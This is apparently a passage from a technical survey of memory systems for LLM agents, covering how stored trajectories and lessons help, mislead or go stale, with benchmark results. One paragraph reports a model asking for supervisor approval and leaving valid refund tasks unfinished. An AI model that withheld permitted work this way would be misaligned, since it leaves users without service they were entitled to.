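XferAgent selects memories partly by their relevance and partly by how well earlier tasks went when those memories were in the prompt. Without the second criterion, its score with Luna fell to 48.17%, equal to the baseline. This is consistent with the IBM finding that relevance is a poor guide to usefulness, although success on a task doesn't prove that a memory in the prompt caused it.

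### Adapting a memory before the agent reads it

Instead of choosing different memories, a program can change them to suit the current task. The ALFWorld agent that Li and colleagues tested in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* did far worse when it retrieved trajectories with outdated commands. Their repair, called MATE, takes the ten retrieved trajectories $R$ and produces a new text $\widetilde{M}$ in five steps:

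$$\widetilde{M} = (S \circ P \circ N \circ E \circ F)(R)$$

The steps run from right to left:

1. $F$ removes the old instructions at the start of each trajectory, which could conflict with the current ones.
2. $E$ finds each action and pairs it with the messages immediately before and after it.
3. $N$ looks up each action in a fixed table of translations. It replaces exact matches and leaves everything else unchanged.
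4. $P$ arranges the result for the type of task. For household chores, it lists each situation, action and effect.
5. $S$ adds memories in order of similarity until the text reaches a length limit.

An old trajectory might contain "put mug 1 in/on shelf 2" when the environment now accepts only "move mug 1 to shelf 2". If the table includes this change, the agent reads the new command along with what happened before and after it. The conversion doesn't use a language model, so the same trajectories always produce the same text.

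The researchers removed individual steps to find out which ones mattered. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on 134 chores.

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No retrieved memory | 72.4 |
| Original trajectories | 20.1 |
| Original trajectories, shortened | 23.1 |
| MATE | 81.3 |
| MATE without translation | 51.5 |
| MATE without removing old instructions | 73.1 |

Shortening the trajectories hardly helped, so their length was not the main problem. Translation made the largest difference, although it changed only 19 of 877 lines. With the larger 72B model, MATE scored 93.3%, compared with 87.3% without retrieved memory and 69.4% with the original trajectories. MATE's advantage over no memory was statistically significant for this model but not for the smaller one.

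Distilled lessons may be less vulnerable to this problem because they contain fewer exact commands. Agent Workflow Memory scored 68.7% with the smaller model, close to the score without memory. ExpeL, which normally supplies whole trajectories alongside its lessons, scored 15.7%.

MATE helped little when the commands were already up to date. When the ALFWorld trajectories were fresh, the smaller model scored 79.9% with the originals and 76.9% with MATE. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, the larger model produced valid plans for up to 11.3% of requests with full trajectories but only 6.4% with MATE, probably because MATE had removed details the model needed.

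The method also has no way to check whether a memory's advice suits the task. It could translate every command in a trajectory about moving a plate and still give that trajectory to an agent that has to wash the plate first.

### Keeping different kinds of experience apart

LifeMem tries to prevent unsuitable lessons by separating trajectories that follow different procedures before writing lessons from them. A language model adds each new trajectory to a cluster of trajectories with a similar workflow, or starts a new cluster if none fits. It then writes a separate lesson from each cluster. For example, booking a flight and returning a purchase might belong in the same cluster if both require the agent to check the customer's details before changing a record.

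A cluster can become too broad as it grows. To detect this, LifeMem turns its $n$ trajectories into embeddings $x_i$ of length 1 and calculates the length of their average:

$$R = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\right\|$$

If all the embeddings are identical, $R$ is 1. If half point in one direction and the other half point 60 degrees away from it, $R$ is about 0.87. LifeMem splits a cluster when it has more than 50 trajectories and $R$ is below 0.95.

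For a new task, the agent receives four similar trajectories from the same environment, along with the lessons from the clusters those trajectories belong to. The commands in the trajectories therefore fit the current environment, while the lessons can include what was learned in other environments.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on tasks from household simulations, online shops, databases and other environments. The table gives average scores after each system had learned from all of them.

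| System | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2-exp | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.8 | 41.1 | 34.0 |
| Synapse | 39.2 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| ExpeL | 41.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| AutoSkill | 33.2 | 40.6 | 35.8 |
| LifeMem | 44.1 | 48.0 | 46.5 |

LifeMem had the highest average score with all three models. Learning later tasks also improved its scores on earlier ones by 3% to 7% on average, whereas AutoSkill, which writes lessons from an unsorted collection of trajectories, saw its scores on earlier tasks fall by 6% to 9%.

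Most of LifeMem's benefit came from the example trajectories. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 42.8 with trajectories alone, 37.6 with lessons alone and 44.1 with both, so adding lessons to the trajectories raised the score by only 1.3 points.

LifeMem's advantage also depended on the order of the tasks. In the main test, similar tasks arrived together, which makes them easier to sort. When tasks arrived in random order, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.6 with LifeMem, 39.4 with ExpeL and 39.2 with Synapse. LifeMem led more clearly with DeepSeek, scoring 44.3 compared with 41.9 for the next-best system. Sorting trajectories in batches of five raised LifeMem's random-order scores to 41.6 with GPT-4o-mini and 46.7 with DeepSeek.

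Separating the experience did not always protect the agent from negative transfer. On web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek scored 48.1 without memory, but between 32.8 and 34.3 with the four memory systems. LifeMem scored 34.1, so it lost almost as much as the systems that kept all their experience together.

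## How lessons go stale

A lesson that was once right can go stale when the tools, the tasks, the user or the agent itself changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, calls this problem "skill drift" when it affects skills, which are stored routines that an agent can reuse.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Lesson that was right | Why it is wrong now |
|---|---|---|
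| Tools or website | Find the Export button in the Reports menu | A redesign moved the button to another menu |
| Mix of tasks | Treat invoice amounts as dollars | The company opened a European office, and half of its invoices are in euros |
| User's situation | Order groceries for two | A third person moved in |
| Agent's own model | Recheck every sum by hand | A new model rarely makes mistakes in sums, so the check wastes time |

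A redesign can suddenly make a lesson wrong for every task, while a change in the mix of tasks can make it go stale more gradually, because it still holds for some of them. Using the earlier figures, where a lesson gains 10 points when it holds and loses 15 when it doesn't, the dollar rule gains an average of 8.75 points per invoice when 95% of invoices are in dollars, but loses an average of 2.5 when only half are.

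Testing a lesson on tasks from when it was written would distinguish staleness from overgeneralization, because a stale lesson's conditions were right then. The AppWorld rule about page limits would have failed this test because its assumption about the default page size was never true. The old ALFWorld trajectories would have passed because their commands still worked at the time.

A change in the mix of tasks can blur this distinction. Suppose a robot writes "Move food to a ceramic dish before heating it" in a household that owns only a microwave. The lesson is right for every heating task the robot can receive, so no test at that point would reveal a problem. The lesson becomes stale when the household buys a stove, but it would have stayed correct if the robot had added "in the microwave." Writing down conditions that seem obvious can therefore protect a lesson against some later changes.

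### Why lifetime counts hide a change

Suppose a rule succeeds 40 times, then a website changes and the rule fails five times in a row. Its lifetime success rate is still 40/45, or 89%, so it looks reliable. ExpeL's votes and IBM's support have the same weakness because both count old and new evidence equally.

A running average gives recent results more weight. One version keeps 80% of the old score at each step:

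$$s_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,s_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,x$$

Here $x$ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. If the score is 1 after the 40 successes, five failures reduce it to $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

| After 40 successes | Lifetime success rate | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 98% | 80% |
| Five failures in a row | 89% | 33% |

If the agent drops rules that score below 50%, the running average removes this one after four failures. The lifetime rate would need 41.

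The disadvantage, shown in the first row, is that a sound lesson loses 20 points if the agent fails once for an unrelated reason, such as a lost connection, and then needs seven successes in a row to get back above 95%. Even if a lesson always has an 80% chance of success, its running average will vary with a standard deviation of about 13 points, as much as a plain average of nine tasks. Keeping 95% of the old score at each step would halve this variation, but the score would still be 77% after the five failures.

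Both measures also depend on the agent using the lesson and noticing when it fails. A rule for an annual report gets only one new result a year. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which deals with skills written for particular software releases, points out that a stale skill may leave no error log. If the agent records the failed attempt as a success, the running average goes up.

### When the user's situation changes

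Three recent studies measure in detail how agents handle outdated memory, but they mainly test facts and user states, such as an address or a broken leg. Their results are only indirect evidence about procedural lessons, because a fact usually has one current value, while a lesson can become wrong in one step or condition and remain right in the rest.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid without openly contradicting it. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. An assistant should work out that a cycling commute is no longer suitable. The researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three kinds of question:

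- A direct question tests whether the assistant recognizes the change, for example by asking whether the user still cycles to work.
- A misleading question assumes the old state, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request tests whether the assistant applies the change unprompted, for example by asking for a commuting plan for the week.

In half of the scenarios, the new information concerns the same attribute as the old memory; for example, both are addresses. In the other half, one attribute affects another, as the leg affects the commute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each half, in that order.

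| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the false assumption | Applies the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |

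LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions. Even then, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the misleading ones. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the old entry it affected, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

The scores for misleading questions may understate the models' abilities. A statement that the user rides every day is the most recent evidence in the conversation, and the user's leg could have healed by then. Some of the other conflicts are also debatable. One scenario treats a scorpion in the user's boot as evidence that they have left Portland, but they could be on holiday. The gap between recognizing a change and applying it is harder to dismiss, because neither of the questions used to measure it contains a false assumption.

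### Outdated notes with new dates

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical task, the model had to choose a meeting room. The prompt contained a current calendar entry for Room B and an old note for Room A. Without the note, every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time.

The researchers then made the note more convincing, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. The second and third columns show how often the models followed the note. The last three columns show the models' accuracy in a separate comparison of ways to present the same conflict.

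| Model size | Followed plain note | Followed most convincing note | Accuracy, items unmarked | Accuracy, dates and sources shown | Accuracy, old note removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19% | 63% | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7B | 0% | 72% | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4B | 0% | 93% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8B | 0% | 100% | 41% | 95% | 100% |

The larger models ignored the plain note but were the most likely to follow the convincing one. On average, a later date made the 8B model follow the note 56 percentage points more often, and the 0.6B model 26 points more often. A difference of one day was enough. Hu and Ramachandran found that the larger models read the dates correctly, so the models may have been applying a sensible rule to a false date.

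If a program dates each stored lesson by its latest rewrite, nightly consolidation could make two-year-old advice look a day old. Storing the date of the original evidence separately would avoid this.

In another set of tasks, the prompt contained an outdated note but no current information, and the models followed the note 92% to 100% of the time. This is little evidence of poor judgment, because the models had no evidence that the note was outdated and no better basis for choosing.

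### Updated facts in tasks with tools

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on the latest value of a fact. The agents handled customer support, computer operations and personal errands. In a typical series, a customer agreed to a refund amount in one episode and changed it in a second, and the agent had to pay the latest amount in a third.

The table shows success rates across three models and the three kinds of work, along with costs from simpler customer-support tasks.

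| Memory | Tasks completed after an update | Cost per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5% | $0.46 |
| All earlier transcripts | 100% | $1.26 |
| Retrieval of similar records | 30–95% | $0.73 |
| Summary rewritten after each episode | 80–100% | $0.95 |
| Store of facts that replaces old values | 70–100% | $0.66 |

Retrieval was unreliable because it could return both the old and new values without indicating which was current. With GPT-4.1-mini, the latest value was among the retrieved records in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number may be a little higher because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

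The researchers also added outdated records to the customer-support memory. With 30% of the records outdated, success fell by 25 percentage points for a system combining retrieval with the fact store. It fell by 20 points for the fact store alone, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Rewriting worked much better here than in the experiments on eroding lessons, probably because a summary can simply replace $20 with $30.

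### Workflows after a website changes

Direct tests on workflows and skills are newer. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests agents that learn on one version of a website and then work on a changed version. Its 355 tasks use GitLab (software project hosting), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (website publishing). The task and the measure of success stay the same while the site changes in one of three ways. A new version or theme can move pages and controls, edits to the page can change its layout and underlying code, and pop-up windows can interrupt the agent.

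The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three models. Unlike Agent Workflow Memory, the other three systems learn routines that the agent can run.

| System | Original site | Altered layout and code | New version or theme | New version with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.1 | 43.4 | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 15.8 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 28.8 | 17.8 | 9.7 |
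| WALT | 46.8 | 43.5 | 41.2 | 19.1 |

All four systems did worse after every change, but the comparison doesn't include an agent without learned skills. Such an agent might also do worse on the new version, and pop-ups would hinder any agent. ASI's figures suggest that stale skills caused only part of its decline. On the new version, it used about 0.10 skills per task and 13.5% of those calls failed, or roughly one failed call per 100 tasks, while its score fell by 12 points. A skill could also run without an error and still do the wrong thing, but at most about one task in ten used a skill.

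In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) used a better control. They moved agents from GitLab 15.7 to versions 16.11 and 18.9 and compared memories from the old version with memories learned afresh on the new one. The existing systems scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower with the old memories. The site's difficulty can't explain this gap, because both sets of memories were tested on the same site. This is good evidence that the old memories had become stale, though they could still have been better than none.

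Old ALFWorld trajectories left a small model scoring far below what it scored without memory. Distilled workflows lowered performance much less.

An outdated procedure doesn't always mislead an agent. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a shopping procedure that added up the prices of the cheapest item in each category. In one task, the cheapest items cost $8 together, but a discount brought another pair down to $7. The model chose the $7 pair every time, with or without the old procedure. Across 32 trials with four kinds of mismatch, it made none of the errors Cao had defined in advance.

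These tasks were short, with one run per condition and all the necessary information in the prompt. In an earlier pilot, the model chose a $36.80 purchase with either of two kinds of procedure and the correct $20.00 purchase without one, but follow-up tests did not find a consistent cause. A plausible explanation for the difference from the website results is that a discount in the prompt is easy to notice, whereas a website agent may have to explore before it finds that a button has moved.

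These direct tests narrow the gap left by the studies of facts, but because they compare fixed situations, they don't show how soon an agent would notice a website change mid-task or correct the lesson afterwards.

### Lessons written by another model

Changing an agent's model can make a lesson unsuitable even if the agent's tools and tasks stay the same. Yao, Zou and colleagues tested whether lessons remain useful after such a change in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, controlled a simulated robot and wrote lessons about procedure, signs of completion and recovery from mistakes. Two other models then used the lessons unchanged. All the models also had a short description of each task's stages, based on a demonstration.

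| Model | Successes without the lessons, of 130 | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 17 |

The lessons clearly helped all three models, but they left out the advice to close the robot's gripper fully around an object before lifting it. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the lessons, usually did this already, so it had no need for the advice. DeepSeek more often set the gripper to the object's measured width, which is too loose to hold it. It did so in 19% of its lifting commands, both with and without the lessons, compared with 5% for GPT-6 Astra.

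Such a lesson works only if the model using it already closes the gripper fully, but this condition is unstated. Replacing the model can break the condition even if the robot and the object stay the same. In the experiment, weaker models received lessons from a stronger one. This doesn't test upgrades, which are more common and may leave a new model with workarounds for mistakes it no longer makes.

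### Letting lessons expire

*SoK* (February 2026), a review of agent skills, reported that few systems looked for changes before a skill failed. The simplest precaution is to give each lesson an expiry date. This takes almost no computation, but the agent has to relearn every sound lesson that expires. With a 90-day limit, a lesson about an annual tax return would expire before its second use. The same limit can also be too long, because an agent whose tools change on day 10 may follow bad advice for another 80 days.

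A time limit can instead trigger a new test. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes Unbrowse, a system in which agents share routines for requesting data directly from websites. Every six hours, Unbrowse resends the stored requests and compares the structure of the responses with its records. It ranks unreliable routines lower and removes broken ones from search results until they pass another check.

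This takes about 120 checks a month for each request. Unbrowse repeats only requests that read data, because repeating a purchase request could place an order. A change to a checkout page can therefore go unnoticed. Comparing the structure of responses also misses changes in meaning. If a shop starts to include tax in its "price" field, the response has the same structure, but a lesson to add tax is now wrong.

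### Preferring recent evidence

Another remedy is to trust the newer of two conflicting entries. Jayaram and colleagues report that Anthropic uses this rule in "dreaming", a process that consolidates its managed agents' memory and removes stale entries.

The success of the fact store in Mishra and Mishra's experiment supports this approach for facts with one current value. The store cost only $0.20 more per 1,000 episodes than no memory. But the approach works only if the system detects the conflict. An entry about a broken leg doesn't explicitly contradict one about a cycling habit, and LightMem left nearly all such pairs unchanged.

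Preferring the newest evidence also fails when the date is wrong, as in the meeting-room tests, or when the new evidence is an exception. If a website is down for maintenance, an agent shouldn't discard a workflow that will work again tomorrow because of one failed attempt. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect in Hu and Ramachandran's tests and sometimes made the models follow the outdated note more often.

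### Checking a lesson before use

An agent can check a lesson at the time of use, regardless of the lesson's age. In SKILL.nb, each workflow step can have a written instruction, code that carries it out, and tests to run before and after the code. If a test fails, the agent follows the written instruction for that step and can still use code for the others. On newer versions of GitLab, SKILL.nb scored 1.7 points lower with its old memory than with a new one on version 16.11, and 0.6 points higher on version 18.9.

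Tests take effort to write and time to run at every step. They also cover only what their author thought to check. A test can confirm that a Submit button exists without detecting that the button now sends a message to everyone instead of saving a draft.

Chen and colleagues tried a lighter check. Before each step, their agent considered up to two actions and judged from the current page which was feasible. This raised ASI's average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3% without relearning any skills. But the gain was 3.9 points on the original site and only 0.5 on the new version without pop-ups, so the check seems to have improved the agent's choice of actions in general more than it repaired stale skills.

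Checks can also identify which part of a skill needs repair. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), does this by comparing a skill's assumptions about its environment with current conditions. The paper recommends that people review suggested repairs before use, especially changes to logins or data formats, so repairs also require human labour.

An agent can also be too suspicious of a correct memory. In Mishra and Mishra's study, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the updated customer-support tasks, even with all the earlier transcripts. The same transcripts had allowed the three main models to complete every task. In some cases, Opus 4.8 quoted the right refund but asked for a supervisor's approval because the only record of the amount was its own earlier messages. This caution may be sensible in a real business, where a customer could invent an agreement,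 but it left valid tasks unfinished.

### Revising everything that depends on a change

When an outdated fact is replaced, other entries that relied on it can remain in memory. Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to find such entries. When a new conversation arrives, a language model identifies possible changes to the user's situation and searches related parts of the memory. If the user breaks a leg, for example, the model checks entries about commuting and exercise as well as health. For each entry, the model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. It then treats only the entries that remain active as current facts.

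With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised overall accuracy on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. The table breaks down the improvement by the same two halves of the test.

| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the false assumption | Applies the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 |
| CUPMEM, using GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 |

CUPMEM usually detected the change but still gave unsuitable advice for more than half of the ordinary requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special memory system, did better on those requests, at 71.0% and 55.0%, though it is a stronger model.

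The method needs extra model calls for every new conversation, and the search may have to cover many entries. A wrong decision can also affect several memories at once. If the model mistakes a holiday for a move, it could retire the user's address, commute and favourite restaurants. Even a correct decision may need reversing, as when the leg heals and the cycling commute becomes useful again. CUPMEM keeps stale entries as history, so they can still be restored.

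Applying this method to lessons would require recording what each lesson assumes. If an application renames a command, a text search can find every workflow that contains the old name, but not a lesson that relies on the command's old behaviour without naming the command. An example is advice to skip a confirmation step because the application used to ask for confirmation automatically.

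## Keeping the original episodes and limiting rewriting

An agent can correct a wrong or outdated lesson more easily if it still has the episodes the lesson came from. Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose that agents keep their trajectories as evidence and write general lessons only when there is good reason to, instead of after every task. The kitchen robot would keep its record of the lasagne, the steel tin and the microwave. If a ceramic dish later cracked on the stove, the robot could look up that record and add back the condition its lesson had left out.

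### The argument from complementary learning systems

The proposal draws on complementary learning systems, a theory of memory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge from many of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should likewise have one store for episodes and another for lessons.

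The argument assumes that a learner needs both specific and general memories, which seems true of both agents and people. A stored program may solve a similar puzzle with hardly any changes, and a general rule about metal in microwaves covers containers a robot has never seen.

The theory also holds that a single fast-learning system would overwrite old knowledge with new, because it uses the same connections for both. Separate stores prevent this. This argument applies less to text memories, because adding a sentence to a file doesn't change the other sentences. Lessons get overwritten only if the designers let a model rewrite them, so banning rewriting could protect the lessons without a second store.

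Another premise is that general knowledge should grow slowly. The brain replays stored episodes, mixing old with new, and the neocortex changes a little each time. This is a reason to keep the episodes, and a computer can keep exact copies. But a language model doesn't consolidate slowly, because a single call can replace a rule supported by hundreds of episodes. Repetition and mixing also made text memories worse in the experiments with repeated puzzles and mixed household chores.

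In later versions of the theory, consolidation is selective, and the brain most readily absorbs new experience that fits existing knowledge. An agent would need some way to judge that fit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that current systems leave the judgment to the same model that writes the lessons. A model that confuses two kinds of puzzle when writing lessons will probably also judge that they belong together.

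The theory is therefore a reason to try separate stores, but it can't show that they work for text. Jayaram and colleagues trace their IBM system to the same theory, yet they treat consolidation as unavoidable.

### How trajectories compare with lessons

To test whether distilling lessons helps at all, Zhang, Lin and colleagues put records of separate episodes directly into the prompt and compared the results with those of three systems that distil the same experience. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld chores completed, averaged over four repeats.

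| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| All trajectories | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| 16 trajectories | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, the full set of trajectories beat ACE by about 16 points. The standard deviation across repeats was 1.0 for the trajectories and 2.8 for ACE, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Just 16 trajectories did about as well as ACE with GPT-5.4-mini and clearly better with GPT-5-mini.

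However, GPT-5.4, a strong model, had first turned each of these trajectories into a description of the situation, a cleaned-up sequence of steps, and a set of "strategic guidelines", so the agent with trajectories was also reading advice. The experiment is good evidence against combining episodes, but it doesn't show that agents do better without written lessons. The ARC-AGI Stream puzzles are a purer test of keeping the original episodes because the agent there received the original code. It scored 76.6%, compared with 38.6% without memory.

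On AppWorld, the trajectories were prose summaries written by Qwen3.5-27B, and the advantage was much less clear. The next table shows the percentage of 100 tasks completed. The researchers tested the full set of trajectories, smaller selections of them, and four lesson systems (ACE with correct labels, ACE without them, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet).

| Model | No memory | All trajectories | Best smaller selection | Best lesson system |
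|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 69 | 76, ACE with labels |
| GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 20 | 19, Agent Workflow Memory |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 64 | 57, ACE with labels |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 74, ACE without labels |

Lessons beat trajectories by three tasks with Qwen and four with Claude Haiku, but trajectories beat lessons by four and seven tasks with the other two models. Most of these margins are small enough to be chance. The comparison also slightly favours trajectories, because the researchers tried six versions of them and only four lesson systems, and the best of six noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of four.

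ACE can also do much better on ALFWorld than the 75.3 it scored here. In *Use and Disuse*, it completed 97.8% of chores with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 78.4% for the same model without memory. The model and procedure were different, so this doesn't show that ACE beats trajectories.

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) provides independent evidence that stored episodes help. Its agent saved its own successful trajectories and used them as examples for later tasks. Accumulating trajectories alone raised the success rate from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft (a game of combining elements), and from 75% to 79% on a set of database tasks. These gains were larger than those from replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, and about the same as those from allowing several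 attempts at each task.

Selecting among the trajectories improved results further. Sarukkai and colleagues ran the agent with several collections of examples, copied the best-performing collections, and kept individual trajectories based on how much they helped as examples. With both methods, the agent reached 93% on ALFWorld. The methods required information about which attempts had succeeded, but the agent didn't have to infer a general rule.

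### Letting the agent decide when to consolidate

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the two-store design on the ARC-AGI Stream puzzles, under three sets of rules:

- Under Force, the model has to turn episodes into lessons at every update, and it can't carry any episodes over to the next one.
- Under Auto, the model chooses whether to keep episodes, delete them, or consolidate them into lessons.
- Under Episodic Management Only, the model can keep or delete episodes but can't write lessons.

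According to the paper's abstract, agents that could choose whether to consolidate "double the accuracy of their forced-consolidation counterparts". The results from ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4 don't support this. The table gives accuracy in percent after 400 puzzles.

| Puzzles per update | Force | Auto | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 49.0 | +5.8 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 39.8 | −8.0 |
| 32 | 59.0 | 55.4 | −3.6 |

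Auto was ahead only with one puzzle per update, and even then by far less than double. Counting the tests after 100 and 200 puzzles as well, it was ahead in three of nine comparisons. Its deficit with eight puzzles per update is unlikely to be chance. Both scores in that row have a standard deviation of 4.2 points over ten runs, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.2^2}{10} + \frac{4.2^2}{10}} \approx 1.9$$

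points, less than a quarter of the gap.

The abstract's claim may come from a different set-up. The ten-run experiment appears to have given the agent correct solutions and tested it on separate puzzles. In another experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts, could keep up to 50 or 100 episodes, and was scored on the puzzles it solved along the way. The paper's main text describes Auto as generally outperforming Force in that experiment, which is a weaker claim than doubling Force's accuracy.

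The agent in these experiments can read its lessons, its stored episodes or both, and the ten-run table doesn't show which it read. If it read only the lessons, the table is weak evidence about the value of keeping episodes. Auto's score of 39.8% with eight puzzles per update is consistent with the agent reading only lessons, since it is almost the same as the score without memory, while stored solutions alone reached 76.6%.

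Whether agents keep episodes by default also depends on the size of the updates. The agent filled all 50 places in its episode store with eight puzzles per update, but held an average of 3.33 episodes with one puzzle per update.

A separate test that varied what the agent reads is more favourable to the proposal. Under Auto, the stored episodes alone produced nearly all of the improvement, the lessons alone never beat having no memory, and the two together did slightly better than the episodes alone. Episodic Management Only did at least as well as Auto. But the lessons were at a disadvantage because the model had written so few. With eight puzzles per update, Auto's lessons covered an average of 2.17 of the six puzzle families, compared with 5.00 under Force, so an agent that read only Auto's lessons had no help with most kinds of puzzle.

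Auto also falls short of the proposal because the program removes episodes from the store when the model consolidates them into a lesson, so the agent loses the evidence for that lesson.

One published update shows the effect. The agent had a single lesson, about puzzles in which two grids are joined side by side. The model then chose two solved puzzles about frames and wrote two new lessons from them. Its output left out the old lesson, so the program deleted it, as it does any lesson the model omits. The frame puzzles hadn't contradicted that lesson. The episode store no longer contained a joining puzzle, so the agent had no example from which to rebuild the lesson. A fairer test of the proposal would keep the original episodes after writing lessons from them.

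### Why agents can't rely on episodes alone

Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that an agent can't keep collecting episodes forever. In their test of very long prompts, 400 puzzles with solutions took up about 251,000 tokens, or roughly 630 per puzzle. At that rate, a one-million-token prompt would be full after about 1,600 puzzles. Tasks with many steps produce much longer records. On AppWorld, they replaced the full trajectories with summaries because the originals would have made the prompt too long.

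An agent could store everything on disk and retrieve only a few episodes or lessons for each task. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM found that near-duplicates then crowd out other entries. If an agent retrieves ten lessons and eight are versions of the advice to request every page of a list, only two places remain for anything else. They therefore consider consolidation necessary for retrieval to work at all, regardless of any cost savings.

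That conclusion is a little too strong. A program can skip duplicates when it retrieves lessons, as IBM's own system does, and leave the stored text alone. But the store would keep growing, and the program would have to sort through the same duplicates before every task. Merging lessons also makes it easier to see how often a problem has come up.

General lessons can also apply to cases the agent hasn't seen. On an IBM platform for business tasks, an agent tried to submit an expense claim before converting a receipt in the HEIC image format, and had to submit it again. When another employee's receipt was a TIFF file, the agent received a lesson from that episode. It converted the receipt to PDF first and submitted the claim once, finishing in 10 steps instead of 13. Jayaram and colleagues present this as a single example, not a controlled test. The original trajectory might also have helped,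 but the agent would have had to work out that the problem wasn't specific to HEIC files.

### Merging without losing lessons

IBM's compromise is the cautious merging described earlier. The model merges only equivalent lessons. The program adds up their support and records whether the evidence for each merged lesson came from successes, failures or both. If the model's output doesn't account for a lesson, the program keeps that lesson unchanged. Before each task, the program selects which lessons the agent should read, and the rest stay in the store.

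For example, suppose the kitchen robot has three lessons: take food out of metal tins before microwaving it, never microwave food in a metal container, and keep ceramic dishes off the stove. The model could merge the two microwave lessons into one with a support of two. The stove lesson would stay separate, with a support of one.

The team's check on total support compares it with the number of original lessons. If $s_j$ is the support of lesson $j$, then for the DeepSeek memory

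$$\sum_{j=1}^{191} s_j = 290$$

The 144 one-off lessons account for 144 of the total. The other 47 account for the remaining 146, or about three each.

This check shows whether a lesson is missing or was counted twice, but not whether a merge was sound. If the model merged the robot's advice about microwaves with its advice about the stove, the new lesson would have a support of three and the total would still be correct. Detecting that error requires going back to the original lessons or episodes, so the merged lesson needs a record of which ones it came from.

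#### How IBM lost provenance without noticing

Merging can easily erase a lesson's provenance. When Jayaram and colleagues prepared their system for use in products, they found that an earlier version of the merging program copied only a fixed list of fields to each merged lesson and dropped the rest, including the support count and a tag that another IBM team relied on.

The merged lessons still read normally, and the program reported no error. But without support counts, the system couldn't distinguish a common lesson from a one-off, and if it had lost the source tasks, it couldn't have matched lessons to new tasks. The team had thought of merging and selection as independent stages. It now runs an automated test to check that merging preserves the support.

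A similar failure affected CUGA, IBM's general assistant. One part of the program never saved new memories, so the agent kept reading a store that didn't grow. The team discovered the fault only after a first evaluation on 50 tasks had shown no significant benefit from memory. It now recommends checking that the number of stored entries increases.

### Waiting for more evidence

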